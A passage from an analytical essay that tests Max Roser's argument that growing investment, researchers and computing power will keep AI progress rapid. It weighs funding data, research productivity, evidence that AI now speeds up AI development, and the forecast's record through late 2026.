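The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, but Roser mentions it only in passing, when he describes the larger resources as "leading to rapid advances in the last few years". He also states the conclusion in two ways. Early in the essay he expects AI to "continue to become more powerful in the coming decades", which would be true even if progress became very slow. By the end he expects it to "continue to develop rapidly", which requires resources to grow at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder. Since he calls this only "one reason" for his expectation, the argument has to make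 continued rapid progress more likely, not prove it.

The scarcity of past resources can be read in two opposite ways. Roser takes it to mean that each dollar achieved a lot, so many more dollars should achieve a lot more. But perhaps money wasn't what held AI back, in which case extra money will do little. Charts of investment can't settle this, because they don't measure what the money achieved.

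### Papers, conferences, jobs and PhDs

Despite their faults, the investment figures leave little doubt that investment has grown. Roser relies on four other charts to show the growth in people and research, and he calls their trends "similar". All four rise, but where the figures can be compared, they rise far less than investment.

Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI papers in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, about 2.5 times as many. Over the same years, corporate investment rose about 13-fold in constant dollars. Roser claims that publications doubled in a decade. Readers can't check this against the chart now on the site, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), because the chart uses CSET's data and starts in 2016. It also leaves out papers without an English title or abstract, and its counts for recent years are incomplete.

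A bigger problem is that a count of papers mostly tracks the work of universities, which now build few of the leading systems. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 papers whose authors had a known affiliation, and companies produced 11.5%. But of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, companies built 87 and universities built one. Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

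Conference attendance reached 101,120 in 2025, about a quarter of it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A researcher who goes to three conferences counts three times in this total. The total also includes people watching online, which makes years harder to compare, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026). Stanford HAI attributes a spike at one large conference in 2021 to its being virtual that year.

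According to Stanford HAI, 2.6% of online job postings in the United States and 4.7% in Singapore asked for AI skills in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains in its notes that one AI skill is enough for a posting to count. The data firm Lightcast updates its list of skills every year. The skills in these postings include ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which an office worker can use without developing any AI. Much of this demand is probably a result of AI's progress, not a resource for it.

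The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose from 132 in 2013 to 442 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Roser expected more students to mean more researchers, and the number of new PhDs has grown by 22% since 2022. But of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went into academia and only eight into industry.

These PhD numbers are small partly because the definition is narrow. Under a broader one that includes related fields such as applied mathematics, US universities alone awarded about 6,000 AI software-related PhDs in 2024. The narrower count also depends on a survey that 61–74% of departments answer, according to Our World in Data's *Share of computer science PhDs specializing in artificial intelligence*, which appears to be the essay's original chart. Its replacement, *Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (2024), leaves out graduates who are self-employed or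 unemployed. Neither chart covers China, which produces more AI-relevant PhDs than the United States and is increasing the number faster, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

None of the four charts shows the number of researchers at companies such as OpenAI or Google. The AI workforce has clearly grown, but probably by much less than investment has, so most of the new money must have gone on something other than hiring more people.

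### Little money, but fast-growing computing power

A large part of the investment went on computing power. Veronika Samborska argues in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) that recent advances have been "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". Developers used more computation to train bigger models on more data. By her figures, the computation used in training has doubled about every six months since 2010, the amount of training data every nine to ten months, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) about every year.

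This explains how the third step works, which Roser's essay doesn't do. Money buys computing power, which developers use to train larger models on more data, and larger models tend to be more capable. Better hardware alone couldn't have sustained a doubling of training computation every six months, which means four times as much each year. Samborska reports that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, a gain of only about a third each year. Developers had to make up the remaining factor of three, mainly by spending more on each model, training for longer or using their chips more efficiently.

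But the same evidence undermines the claim that AI advanced with few resources. Roser described the growth in computation in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published less than four months before the investment essay. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took more than five million times as much computation to train as AlexNet, the largest system of 2012, yet training it cost only an estimated $9–23 million. In the decade before the essay, AI research had little money by today's standards, but the computation available to it grew rapidly. Much of that growth was cheap. The cost of computing on graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, fell by more than 99% between 2006 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

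A better version of the argument would leave out scarcity. AI became more capable as developers used more computation, and the supply of computation is still growing quickly, so AI should become more capable still. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But this version depends on computation continuing to grow, whereas Roser's conclusion stresses that resources are now much larger. An endnote to his 2022 article cites an estimate that growth in training computation will probably slow to the pace of Moore's Law in the early 2030s. By the article's figures, training computation would then double about every 20 months instead of every six. The investment essay doesn't mention this estimate.

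Scale also isn't the only cause of progress. Roser's 2022 article lists algorithms alongside computation and data, and notes that the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling exponentially. More recently, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, through more careful selection of training data. Samborska claims only that "a lot of" the recent improvement came from scaling, which is consistent with other causes contributing.

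### Objections to the argument

Economists have a well-developed reason to doubt that more resources keep progress rapid. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divide progress into two parts:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity has fallen in almost every field it examines. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years. If AI follows this pattern, a 20-fold rise in funding speeds up progress by much less than 20-fold.

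The chip industry also provides the best reply to this objection. Its progress stayed rapid for decades because the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for their falling productivity. Corporate investment in AI, in constant dollars, doubled about every two and a half years between 2013 and 2025. At face value, that growth would keep the pace of progress steady even if the productivity of AI research halved that often, which is about five times as fast as research productivity falls in the economy as a whole. But the total includes takeovers, which may fund no research, and no industry's funding can double that often forever. Diminishing returns are therefore a weak objection to Roser's forecast for the next few years, but a serious one to his forecast for the "coming decades".

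Another objection is that, according to the essay's own lead chart, corporate investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, just as language models improved sharply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If progress depended on this money, progress should have slowed when investment fell.

There are good replies. Most of the fall was in takeovers, and the largest data-centre operators were spending more in 2023 than in 2021. Money also takes time to have an effect, so a model released in 2023 may have depended heavily on funding from 2021. And developers were still scaling up. Our World in Data gives GPT-4's training data as almost 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-2 four years earlier. These replies support the idea that resources matter, but they also imply that the deal totals are a poor measure of the resources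 that matter most.

Progress may also attract investment. Investors saw what ChatGPT could do and then put far more money into generative AI. In that case, investment and capability would rise together even if the investment achieved nothing.

Investment and progress in AI probably drive each other. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold early in 2026. He points out that more revenue also means more money for computing power, so better models help pay for the next ones. This makes continued progress more likely while customers and investors stay enthusiastic, but a disappointing generation of models would cut the funding for its successors. Roser treats the extra money as something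 AI now has "at its disposal", when much of it depends on further results.

### AI systems that help to build AI

Roser covers AI's contribution to its own development in one sentence, and his only example is neural architecture search. By late 2026, that contribution had become one of the most important questions about the pace of progress, and the leading companies' experience differed.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

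Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR offered no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings to show no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. That would directly answer the economists'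 objection, but the findings cover only one company over about a year.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed its latest model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment, which is close to Roser's explanation. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

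In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI ran a narrower test, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

These findings are compatible, because an AI system that writes code and runs experiments can save researchers a lot of time without having good research ideas. How much this speeds up a laboratory depends on the share of its work that is coding and running experiments, and on its spare computing power.

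If METR is right, Roser's aside deserves more weight than his charts of papers and PhDs. A company can now buy some research labour as computing power, without waiting for universities to train more people. That strengthens the link between money and progress, and makes counts of human researchers a worse guide to how much research AI companies can do.

### The forecast's record so far

Roser's forecast has held up very well in the three years and eight months since he made it. In December 2022 he wrote in Our World in Data that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts". On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician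 just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

Progress on paid work has been just as quick. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When it was introduced, the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

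This success supports the argument only modestly. Roser gave no dates or probabilities, so many outcomes would have counted as rapid development. Someone who ignored money and extended the trend of the previous ten years would have made the same forecast. Progress could also have come from better algorithms or from AI's help with research, with the growth in funding playing a smaller part than Roser thought.

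A period when funding and progress moved in different directions is a better test of the essay's argument than the forecast's success. The closest example is the funding slump of 2021 to 2023, which fits an argument based on computing power much better than one based on the essay's chart of corporate investment.
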